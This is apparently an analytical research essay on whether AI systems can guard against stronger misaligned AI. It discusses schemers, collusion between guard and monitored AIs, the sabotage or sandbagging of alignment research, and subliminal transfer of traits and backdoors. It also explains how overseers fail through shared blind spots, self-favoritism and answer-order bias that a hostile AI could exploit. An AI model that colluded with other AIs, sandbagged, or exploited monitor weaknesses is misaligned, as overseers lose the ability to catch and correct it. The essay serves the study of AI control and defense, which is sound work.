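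The rule assumes that the AI behaves the same way in later tasks, but a misaligned AI might wait to misbehave until a task matters more. Continued random checks would still catch an AI that has to misbehave often. If people closely examine 2% of its outputs and recognize every fault they examine, the chance of catching at least one of *k* faults is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 87% for a hundred faults but only 2% for one. Random checks therefore work better against an AI that steals a little computing power every day than against one that needs to succeed only once. To guard against a single harmful act, people have to examine every action that could do irreversible harm, which is feasible only if there are few such actions and people can tell which they are.

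People could also take longer over decisions. Recchia and colleagues allowed some of their freelancers extra time and paid them a bonus for each correct answer, but few used the time. Delay also adds to the lag between defenders and the strongest AI, and an attack may be over before a committee meets. Defenders can avoid some of this delay by acting quickly when they can undo the action, such as disconnecting a suspicious server, and reserving the slow process for decisions they can't reverse.

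The hardest decisions are both urgent and expensive, such as whether to shut down a company's best model because an AI overseer has flagged it as misaligned. Christiano doubts that people will strongly agree about catastrophic risk from AI before the risk is substantial. An executive who can't follow the overseer's reasoning has an easy excuse to wait for better evidence.

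## Whether the defending AIs can be trusted

An executive who can't follow an AI overseer's reasoning has to decide whether to trust its conclusions. Pessimists think this problem ruins the idea of using AI to defend against AI. Their objection extends one from Leahy and colleagues, who thought Carlsmith's strategy puts its steps in the wrong order.

### The circularity objection

The objection has four steps:

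1. People can stop the strongest AI only with the help of AI guards of similar ability.
2. The guards help only if they are trustworthy, which means that they try to protect people and won't side with the AI they are guarding against.
3. Nobody knows how to make AIs of that ability trustworthy. This is the alignment problem.
4. The plan therefore works only if people have already solved the alignment problem, in which case they would hardly need the guards.

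One objection to step 1 is that a guard doesn't have to match the strongest AI. It can trail by up to the margin, so people only have to trust an AI somewhat weaker than the one they fear. On the invented scale, with people at 100 and a margin of 20, an AI at 115 can't win even if it is hostile, so people can study it without risking everything. If it is trustworthy and joins the defense, the danger threshold rises from 120 to 135. People can then study an AI at 130, which could have beaten them without the guard.

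Repeating this avoids the circularity because each trusted AI helps people judge the next, much like a chain of overseers. But people have to judge the first AI without AI help, and wrongly trusting it is worse than having no guard. If the AI at 115 only pretends to be loyal, the threshold is still 120 while people believe it is 135, and they may build an AI at 130 that they would otherwise have avoided.

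Yudkowsky expects AIs to fool people in this way. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that an AI which understands its situation can choose what it shows people, and can hide that understanding. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he makes fun of the hope that an AI will be able to help before it can deceive. His imaginary French officials plan to kidnap a German baby, raise him to answer questions, and ask him how to defeat Germany once he is old enough to predict its behavior but too young to think of lying. The joke assumes that no such age exists, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue for this in the essay. He says only that the difficulties of the proposal would need a post of their own.

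Researchers call an AI a *schemer* if it pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, a commenter who is apparently Ryan Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 40% that AIs just capable enough to automate safety research would scheme if developers made no special effort to prevent it. At those odds, depending on an untested defending AI would be reckless. But defending AIs that don't scheme would also be common, so the problem would be telling them apart from the schemers, which is easier than inventing a way to make every AI trustworthy.

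### Guards that people use without trusting them

Other replies attack step 2 by arguing that a guard can be useful even if nobody knows what it wants.

One way to use a defending AI without having to trust it is to check its work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, you could judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its claims or by asking who wrote it and how. A bank repairing a security hole that an AI found only has to check the output.

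Carlsmith warns that people judge research partly by how it was produced, more than they may notice. When a colleague hands in research, you usually have good evidence that they were trying to do it well, so you look mainly for honest mistakes. That evidence may be harder to get about an AI, so a level of checking that works among human researchers could fail with AIs that are no more skilled than they are. He adds that human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

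With some methods, the AI's motives can't affect whether the answer is correct. For example, a computer program can search through a huge number of possibilities to find out whether any input could crash a piece of software. An AI can suggest where the program should look first, but the program checks every step by fixed rules. Good suggestions help it finish sooner, and a hostile AI can waste the program's time but can't make it give a wrong answer. As with proofs in Lean, someone still has to ask the right question, and this method doesn't help with questions that people can't state exactly.

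A defending AI may also have no aims at all. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) traces that picture to an idealized model of human decision makers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes relying instead on "oracles", systems that answer critical questions without acting as agents. He thinks people can easily prevent such systems from conspiring, so even superintelligent ones could work on AI safety.

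As Edelman pointed out to Christiano, AIs without long-term goals would have no reason to conspire. But people have to know that a particular system lacks them. An AI trained to complete long tasks might have such goals and still answer questions politely. Step 3 therefore still applies in a weaker form, since people need to confirm that an AI lacks long-term goals but don't need to give it good ones. This should be easier for a small system that does one job than for a general assistant that is also used as an oracle.

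### Bargains that leave people out

If the guards do have aims of their own, people could still try to exploit the conflicts between those aims. AIs whose goals differ from ours probably have different goals from each other too, so people might arrange things so that each AI does better by betraying the others than by betraying people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this hope before arguing against it.

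Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives the best-known reason to expect this to fail. He thinks that if there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, the natural outcome would be for the twenty to cooperate and leave humanity out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal form of the bargain he has in mind. The AIs read each other's code and negotiate terms that give each one as much control over the future as it could have expected to win by fighting. They then adopt a shared goal that reflects the agreement. People can't take part because they can't understand the code well enough to know who will keep a promise.

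Yudkowsky applies this to a guard that checks another AI's designs. One AI, which wants to fill the universe with staples, designs tiny machines for people. Another, which secretly wants paperclips, inspects the designs. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, both AIs gain, although neither cares about what the other wants. In Yudkowsky's account, cutting off messages between the two AIs may not help, because each could work out what the other would agree to. The inspector also has to read the designs, so people can't completely isolate it from the designer.

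A guard AI that cares only about its own share will report a plot if people offer it a reward worth more than it expects to gain by joining. Suppose that control of everything is worth 100 to each AI, and that a share is worth proportionately less. If *n* AIs plot together for equal shares and have a chance *p* of succeeding, each expects 100*p*/*n*, so a reward worth more than that would be enough.

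| Number of plotters | Chance of success | Share that people must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | more than 50% |
| 2 | 20% | more than 10% |
| 20 | 100% | more than 5% |
| 20 | 20% | more than 1% |

Better defenses lower *p*, which reduces how much people must promise a guard to keep it loyal, even if the guard is thoroughly misaligned. The guard also has to believe that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will, they have to promise ten times as much, which in the first two rows would be everything or more. People could keep small promises to AIs now, which would give later AIs some reason to believe them. They could also test guards with fake offers to conspire, so that a guard would hesitate to accept a real one.

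The calculation assumes that the plotters trust each other completely, which is the hardest part of the deal. In Yudkowsky's example, the inspector has to verify the designer's commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences could not do. By his account, this kind of bargain is therefore a danger from superintelligences, not from the first guards on the ladder. Today's AIs consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a statement of intentions, and an AI would have to overcome this before it could rely on another's promise. People would need the same ability to read an AI's intentions to escape step 3, so two AIs that found a reliable method would have good reason to keep it secret.

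Drexler gives another reason to expect conspiracies to be hard, which is that collusion becomes more difficult as the AIs involved differ more in knowledge, abilities and situation, and as their roles set them against each other, as with auditors, competitors and testers. He also thinks adding more AIs can make it harder. This may hold for AIs that different companies trained on different data, but copies of one model are less diverse, even when they do different jobs.

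Yudkowsky has conceded, in an exchange with Drexler, that people might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate with each other. He asked what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could be very good at limited tasks such as engineering design and simulated attacks. People could use them to build defenses before a hostile AI appears, and could keep resources out of its reach. This is in effect the relative view's answer, and it shifts the question from whether the defending AIs are loyal to what they can build in the time available.

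People have looked to human history for evidence on both sides. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* asks the reader to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe in a territory that two industrial nations have visited. A commenter objected that the colonial powers fought each other instead of uniting against the people they colonized, and that various tribes took one side or the other. This is a good objection to the idea that the strong always combine against the weak, but it is only somewhat reassuring, because European powers often left their native allies out of the peace settlement. Someone else pointed out to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more than with the citizens they represent, yet the courts mostly work. But other people can disbar or imprison lawyers, so the courts are a reason for optimism only if humans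 keep enough power to punish defending AIs that conspire.

### When AIs research how to make AIs trustworthy

People could also try to make step 3 false by having AIs solve the alignment problem. Bowkis and colleagues warned that this might produce a convincing but false case for safety even if no AI meant to deceive anyone. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) illustrates the same worry with a story quoted from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In the story, a company builds an AI that can dramatically speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test it without building the superintelligence, so the company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead.

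When Demski asked AIs for proofs in his own mathematical research, they produced plausible arguments that, on close reading, assumed what they were meant to prove. The flaws in newer models' proofs took him longer to find, and he suspected that the proofs were becoming more convincing faster than they were becoming more accurate. AIs have improved enormously at mathematics since, but mathematics has strict methods for exposing mistakes. He argues more generally that training corrects the errors people notice soon and leaves the ones that take longer to appear. He describes a developer who thought a new app-building tool was like magic, then lost most of his enthusiasm over a few hours. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks before they notice the problems.

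A commenter objected that an AI which produces plausible nonsense would never become dangerous, because its ideas for improving itself would also sound good and fail. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change to an AI has an immediate benefit, and discard it if it doesn't, but can't test its long-term effects as easily. Bad ideas for raising capability would therefore waste some time, while bad ideas for controlling a future system would survive. This reply is strong because it explains how the capabilities loop could have an advantage over the safety loop even if no AI is scheming.

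The commenter also doubted that nonsense was the main problem, because companies might build superintelligence anyway if the AIs said "I don't know" instead. Demski agreed that his proposal to make AIs more honest about their limits depends on the leading companies caring what the AIs conclude.

Researchers have the best chance of avoiding Demski's problem when they can measure success. In August 2026, automated researchers reportedly mitigated all ten of the failures for which Anthropic had chosen metrics and small test models. This counts against a broad version of the circularity objection, since people could check the scores without trusting the AI that suggested the fixes. It also supports Carlsmith's advice to start with research that produces measurable results.

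The study is much weaker evidence about the guards in step 2. People had already identified the ten failures, and none of the small models could have threatened anyone if a remedy had failed. Guarding against the strongest AI would include finding failures that nobody has listed, in a system that may be hiding them. An AI could be excellent at raising the ten scores and still be willing to sabotage work on its own successor, where it might care about the outcome. The study shows that people can get useful alignment work from AIs before they can trust them with everything, but it doesn't show that this work will produce a trustworthy guard.

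In the comments on *The Problem*, a MIRI staff member who helped with the essay, and who calls their own views unusual within MIRI, denied that Carlsmith's safety feedback loop exists in the way the capabilities loop obviously does. They saw no reason to expect AIs to speed up safety work as much as capabilities work, and no sign that companies had the incentive to make this happen. The staff member thought further progress would probably widen the gap, and that a halt or pause was the most plausible way for safety to gain an edge.

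The commenter who is apparently Greenblatt answered with a calculation about a company whose AIs match the best human experts and are almost perfectly aligned with its wishes. He guessed that it could run the equivalent of three million researchers, a figure that already includes each AI working at about fifty times human speed. If the company assigned a fifth of them to alignment, they would do roughly as much work in two months as ten thousand top experts do in eight years. He concluded that even a modest share of effort would probably be enough, unless AI progress was extremely fast or alignment extremely difficult.

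The staff member replied that this assumes the hard part by starting with aligned AIs. This is the circularity objection again, now narrowed to whether something like present techniques could align an AI at about the level of a top expert. The person who appears to be Greenblatt thought this was plausible with some effort, though he would doubt anyone who put the risk of the approach below 3%. The staff member thought that methods that work on current models might well fail on an AI doing open-ended research that nobody can easily check.

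In *The Problem*, MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash program to solve alignment could recognize a good solution. Its organizer would need enough expertise to identify the real experts among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate their favorite proposals, and those experts might at first have to reject every proposal they received. A company that couldn't identify the real experts would have little hope of choosing AIs that judge solutions well.

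### Before people hand over control

In Carlsmith's plan, people can benefit from automated research without handing over control. He aims first for an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product), meaning AIs that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still supervise these AIs, for example by letting the research run and stepping in only when they found a problem. He uses *hand-off* for a later stage, when people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

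Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is a better first target than superintelligence. If people could work out by themselves how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and use it to get there faster. He doesn't expect a lack of ability to be the obstacle, since an AI able to escape human control should also be able to do expert alignment research. A rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself.

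People would first have to settle Carlsmith's doubts about sabotage and about telling good research from bad. He lists other ways the effort could fail. The AIs could hold back their best work. There could be too few examples and too little expert feedback to teach an AI a young field, or too little practical work on the tools it needs. Even with the MVP, the company could fail to give it enough computing power and time. He thinks these practical failures are extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to them.

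Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a larger step, full deference, in which AIs would do almost all the work of building their successors, deal with dangers from elsewhere, and make the strategic decisions. People would still make the decisions that depend on their values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run, and the AIs would still accept correction from them.

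According to the essay, the first AIs to take over the work from humans must not be schemers. They must faithfully pursue people's interests on huge, confusing tasks where nobody can check the result, and must have good judgment where feedback is poor. They don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make each new generation better aligned and wiser than the last, which the essay calls being in a *Basin of Good Deference*. The writer is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unsure how it would work or how hard it would be to reach.

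These conditions only partly answer the circularity objection. The essay says that a large fraction of the difficulty lies in avoiding schemers, but mostly assumes that somebody has solved that problem separately. It also assumes that tests of the AIs' behavior aren't misleading. Under those assumptions, people only need to align an AI slightly more capable than a top expert, rather than a superintelligence. The essay recommends handing over at about that level, because weaker AIs are easier to oversee and have a harder time taking over. Such AIs might already run more than thirty times as fast as a person.

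After the handover, the AIs would have to spend some of their effort on keeping their successors trustworthy. Redwood expresses this effort as a ratio, here called *t*, to the effort needed to raise capability. If a company leads its closest rival by *L* months, both have the same resources, and the rival spends nothing on safety, the company progresses at 1/(1 + *t*) of the rival's pace. The rival then catches up after *L*(1 + *t*)/*t* months, during which the company makes *L*/*t* months' worth of progress. With a three-month lead, that is twelve months' worth if *t* is 0.25, three months' if *t* is 1, and about nine days' if *t* is 10.

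Redwood thinks any value in this range is possible, and expects the cost to fall eventually as thinking becomes cheap compared with computing power. The AIs could also lengthen the lead by negotiating with rivals or giving them better safety methods. If the first AIs are good enough, the essay gives them perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with about one month's lead. This estimate assumes the hardest requirement is met, so it isn't the chance that the whole plan would work.

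Between ordinary supervision and full deference, a company could hand over one kind of work at a time. It might let AIs run experiments while people still choose the strategy and can still shut everything down. Redwood expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference. But it also expects human work to become too slow to compete, so a company in a close race might hand over the remaining decisions before it had learned much from handing over the earlier ones.

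## Flaws that defender and opponent share from training

A defending AI can be completely loyal and still fail, because it may have learned the same mistakes as the AI it guards against. People can use several defenders to guard against the mistakes of any one, but how much this helps depends on how often the defenders make the same mistakes.

Suppose five overseers check every action, any one of them can raise the alarm, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a harmful action is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. This blind spot covers 1% of harmful actions, so the five together miss about one in 100, a thousand times as many as before, even though each overseer still misses 10%.

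Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause* model. Let *q* be the chance that one part fails and *β* the share of its failures that hit every part at once. The chance that *n* parts all fail is then about

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*.

Adding parts shrinks the second term quickly but doesn't change the first. The table shows the chance that every overseer misses a harmful action when each one misses 10% of them.

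| Number of overseers | No shared misses | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If overseers share a tenth of their misses, going from three overseers to five catches almost nothing more. Cutting the shared part to a hundredth would reduce about tenfold the number of problems that all five miss.

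Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

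Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, often from different universities, so the students seem to have made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

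Testing can't easily show whether failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such high reliability. To show that five AI overseers fail together less than once in a million cases, people would need millions of realistic cases and the right answer to each.

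### How AIs come to make the same mistakes

AIs have more reasons than those students to share mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so an error common online can end up in all of them. A company may also build both its assistant and its monitor from one *base model*, the general-purpose system produced by the first and largest stage of training. Some developers train one model on another's outputs. Many reward similar behavior in later training, and a firm can copy a rival's methods or build on its model.

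Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, so models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. Among 349 models on another 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

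In the larger group, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic design about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Whatever the explanation, buying guards from both companies would have added almost no variety.

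The errors also become more alike as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

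If the trend continues, better AI would make each defender more capable but also make the defenders' mistakes more alike, so a team of five would improve less than each member would. That would weaken one reason for optimism under the relative view.

Nobody has shown which route matters most. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, which suggests similar rewards play a part. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used a reward-based method to train three small models as judges, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They tested only one method, on small models, so rewards may still matter in the much longer training of leading systems.

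### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's outputs can also pass on traits that nobody can see in those outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats a version of it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls and train a "student", another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then tends to name owls as its favorite animal.

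The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect transmitted skills and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular cue. But the effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

Blank and colleagues explain that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers pushes its activity in the same direction, which also represents a love of cats if the student is a copy of the same model. Other models represent ideas differently. When the researchers shifted the OLMo model in the direction of a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

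This could matter for a company that trains a small monitor on the outputs of its strongest model. If both come from the same base model, the monitor might pick up a trait that no reader could find in the training data. Filtering out suspicious sentences wouldn't help, because the numbers in these experiments contained none.

However, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the original model. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on wording. In one test, training raised the share of answers naming wolves from 9% to 50%, but only to 13% when the researchers left out the opening instruction that the student had seen during training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's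 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though OpenAI doesn't publish how its customer training service works.

A company can avoid most of this risk by building its monitor from a different base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also describes a way to identify a trait from how training changed the student model, without seeing the training data. Neither precaution helps much with errors that models learned from the same public text.

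### A blind spot, a bias and a goal

Two AIs with a shared blind spot can miss the same error without either intending to. Kim and colleagues showed how this distorts oversight when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. An overseer weaker than the AI it checks would often make the second kind of error.

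An overseer biased toward similar models is lenient even with mistakes it could have noticed. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For instance, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The link weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

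This bias is hard to tell apart from good judgment, because a judge may favor its relatives' answers when they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Judges from four families of open models, all a few generations old, gave their relatives' answers between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Human ratings of quality did not explain the difference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word. This statistically accounted for much of the effect, but may not have caused it.

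A few points of favoritism would matter most when the evidence is close. Overseers may also have cruder weaknesses. When Awuni and colleagues showed their judges the same two answers in the opposite order, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. On average, the judges preferred whichever answer came first. Any AI that controlled the order could exploit this preference.

A shared goal is the only one of these problems that requires intent. If a guard and the AI it watches are copies of one misaligned model and both want the same future, the guard may recognize an attack and let it through. The two wouldn't need to make a deal first, because they would have no conflicting interests to settle.

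Studies of the mistakes AIs share can't show whether they also share goals. Two AIs might make different errors in chemistry while both wanting power, or the same errors while both being harmless. Overseers can look for a defender's blind spots and biases by testing it on cases with known answers, but a defender with a hidden goal could pass every test. To learn what it wants, they would need other evidence, such as how its developers trained it.

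Similarity sometimes helps defenders, though. A defender that searches its own software with the same model as an attacker will tend to find the same holes, and the holes both miss do no harm until an attacker uses a different model. Similarity is a much bigger problem when an overseer has to catch a deception, because an AI can learn the weaknesses of an overseer built like itself by examining its own.

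### How many opinions a panel of AIs is worth

Researchers can summarize shared errors as the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information as a panel. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, this effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when *ρ* is 0, but to only one when *ρ* is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

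Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single judge did as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlation.

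*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different task, checking product data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues asked three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each question didn't reduce the overlap in the stronger models' errors on this set.

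These results probably overstate the problem somewhat, because researchers count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the official answer, and some official answers are wrong. Suppose each judge disagrees with 8% of the official answers, and 3% of the official answers are wrong. Even if the judges' real mistakes were independent, they would appear to err together more than four times as often as chance predicts. Wrong official answers matter less for weak judges, since most of their disagreements are real mistakes. Some of the reported growth in shared errors may therefore reflect strong models agreeing on the truth, but it would take many wrong official answers to explain all of it.

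### Overseers from other developers or of another kind

Choosing overseers from different developers helped somewhat in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It didn't help among the strongest models in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini.

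Adding weaker models did help, because the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

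The drawback of using weaker overseers depends on how people combine their verdicts. Suppose the main overseer misses 10% of harmful actions. A second overseer from a rival developer is equally good but shares half of the main one's misses. A few more misses overlap by chance, so the pair misses about 5.3%. If the second overseer were much weaker and missed 30%, but independently of the first, the pair would miss 3%. Even an independent overseer that missed half of all harmful actions would be slightly more useful than the rival developer's. This works only if either overseer can raise the alarm alone. In a majority vote, several weak overseers could outvote a strong one that had detected the attack. But if any overseer can raise the alarm, weak ones will probably add many false alarms for people to check.

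Choosing a more varied panel of LLM judges may not require giving up much accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges in a fixed pool. In all eight cases tested, replacing one member could make the panel both more accurate and more independent.

A stronger model can also gain more from training on a weaker model's answers if the weaker model has learned different things. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones that had received extra training for the task. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%, and the gains were larger where the two models' mistakes overlapped less. This gives a company another reason to want a supervisor that differs from its strongest model, even if the supervisor is less capable overall.

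Using another kind of AI doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster type of judging model. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one model of the cheaper type. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, ambiguous instructions or disagreement among the human raters. Overseers that don't learn from text may be more likely to make different mistakes. A program that checks proofs, or a rule that blocks every large payment until someone phones the customer, has weaknesses, but they don't come from training on internet text. People are also partly independent of AIs, though less so if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own.

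All of these studies measure overlap on questions that nobody chose to defeat the panel. A hostile AI would look for whatever the overseers miss together, so two overseers that overlap on only 1% of ordinary cases could both fail on nearly every case the AI selects. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring shared errors on the answers that an AI produces after it has trained against the judges, instead of assuming that judges from different developers are independent. It also points out that disagreement among overseers can't reveal an error that they all make. To find those errors, people need cases whose right answers they know from another source, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples.

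## How far defenders' tools lag behind the strongest AI

Even a varied panel of AI overseers consists only of AIs that somebody has already tested, bought and installed. A laboratory may already be running a stronger AI that nobody outside can use. This lag has several causes, and defenders control only some of them.

### From the end of training to daily use

A hospital that wants a newly trained model to watch its network must wait while the developer tests the model for weeks or months, sometimes with outside help. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The developer may then offer the model only to selected customers, in case it has misjudged the risks. Even after a wider release, filters may block the hospital's requests, because checking whether a security hole is real often means writing code that attacks it. The hospital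 also has to find the money, sign a contract and satisfy its lawyers that patient records will stay private. Finally, its staff have to connect the model to their logs and learn which of its alarms to believe.

The delays in this table are invented, but they show how the stages add up.

| Stage | Delay in this example |
|---|---|
| Internal testing | 2 months |
| Release to selected customers only | 1 month |
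| Waiting for an exemption from the filters | 2 months |
| Purchase | 3 months |
| Integration | 4 months |
| Total | 12 months |

The developer controls the first three stages, and the hospital controls the last two. If the developer skipped testing and released the model to everybody without filters, this hospital would still be seven months behind.

An AI that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems skips all five stages. The company's security staff have to catch it, and they are using an older model unless they have already set up the new one as a guard. They may have good reason not to, since copies of a misaligned model could share its goals. Without the new model, the gap is the whole step from the company's previous model to its new one.

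### Multiplying speed by delay

The defenders' gap is the speed of progress times this lag, and recent figures show how large it can be.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the leading score rises by 15 points a year, roughly its recent pace, defenders whose tools are four months behind trail by 15 × 4/12 = 5 points. If progress becomes four times as fast, the same four-month lag leaves them 20 points behind.

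Faster AI would probably shorten some of the hospital's delays. If AI does the testing and integration four times as fast, those stages take 1.5 months instead of six. The contract, the budget and the exemption still take six months, so the total lag falls from 12 months to 7.5. But progress is now 60 points a year, so the gap grows from 15 points to 37.5.

Most organisations also upgrade in steps. Suppose a bank installs a new tool once a year and always picks one that is four months old. Just after the upgrade, the tool trails the strongest AI by 5 points. Just before the next upgrade, it is sixteen months old and trails by 20 points, so an attacker who knew the bank's schedule would wait until around then.

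Index points do not measure how much harm an AI could do. A model can gain points by getting better at mathematics without getting better at breaking into networks, and nobody knows how many points an AI would need to defeat its opponents. A dangerous skill can also jump without an unusual rise in the index. GPT-5.5 scored 2 points more than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. That is an ordinary pace, but AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were far above both of the trends it had estimated for AI's hacking skills. AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. If it has, defenders of computer networks are falling behind faster than the index suggests.

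### Measured delays

Most measurements of lag compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that people can use only through the developer. They show how long defenders without special access wait for an equally capable tool that no company can withdraw or restrict.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in their scores was 8 points, although the formula gives only 5 for a four-month lag. One possible reason is that capability arrives in jumps, which makes a lag hard to define. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It had overtaken GPT-5, released eight months before, but not Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before. So its lag was between five and eight months, which by the formula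 would mean a gap of 6 to 10 points. The actual gap was about 8 points once GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later.

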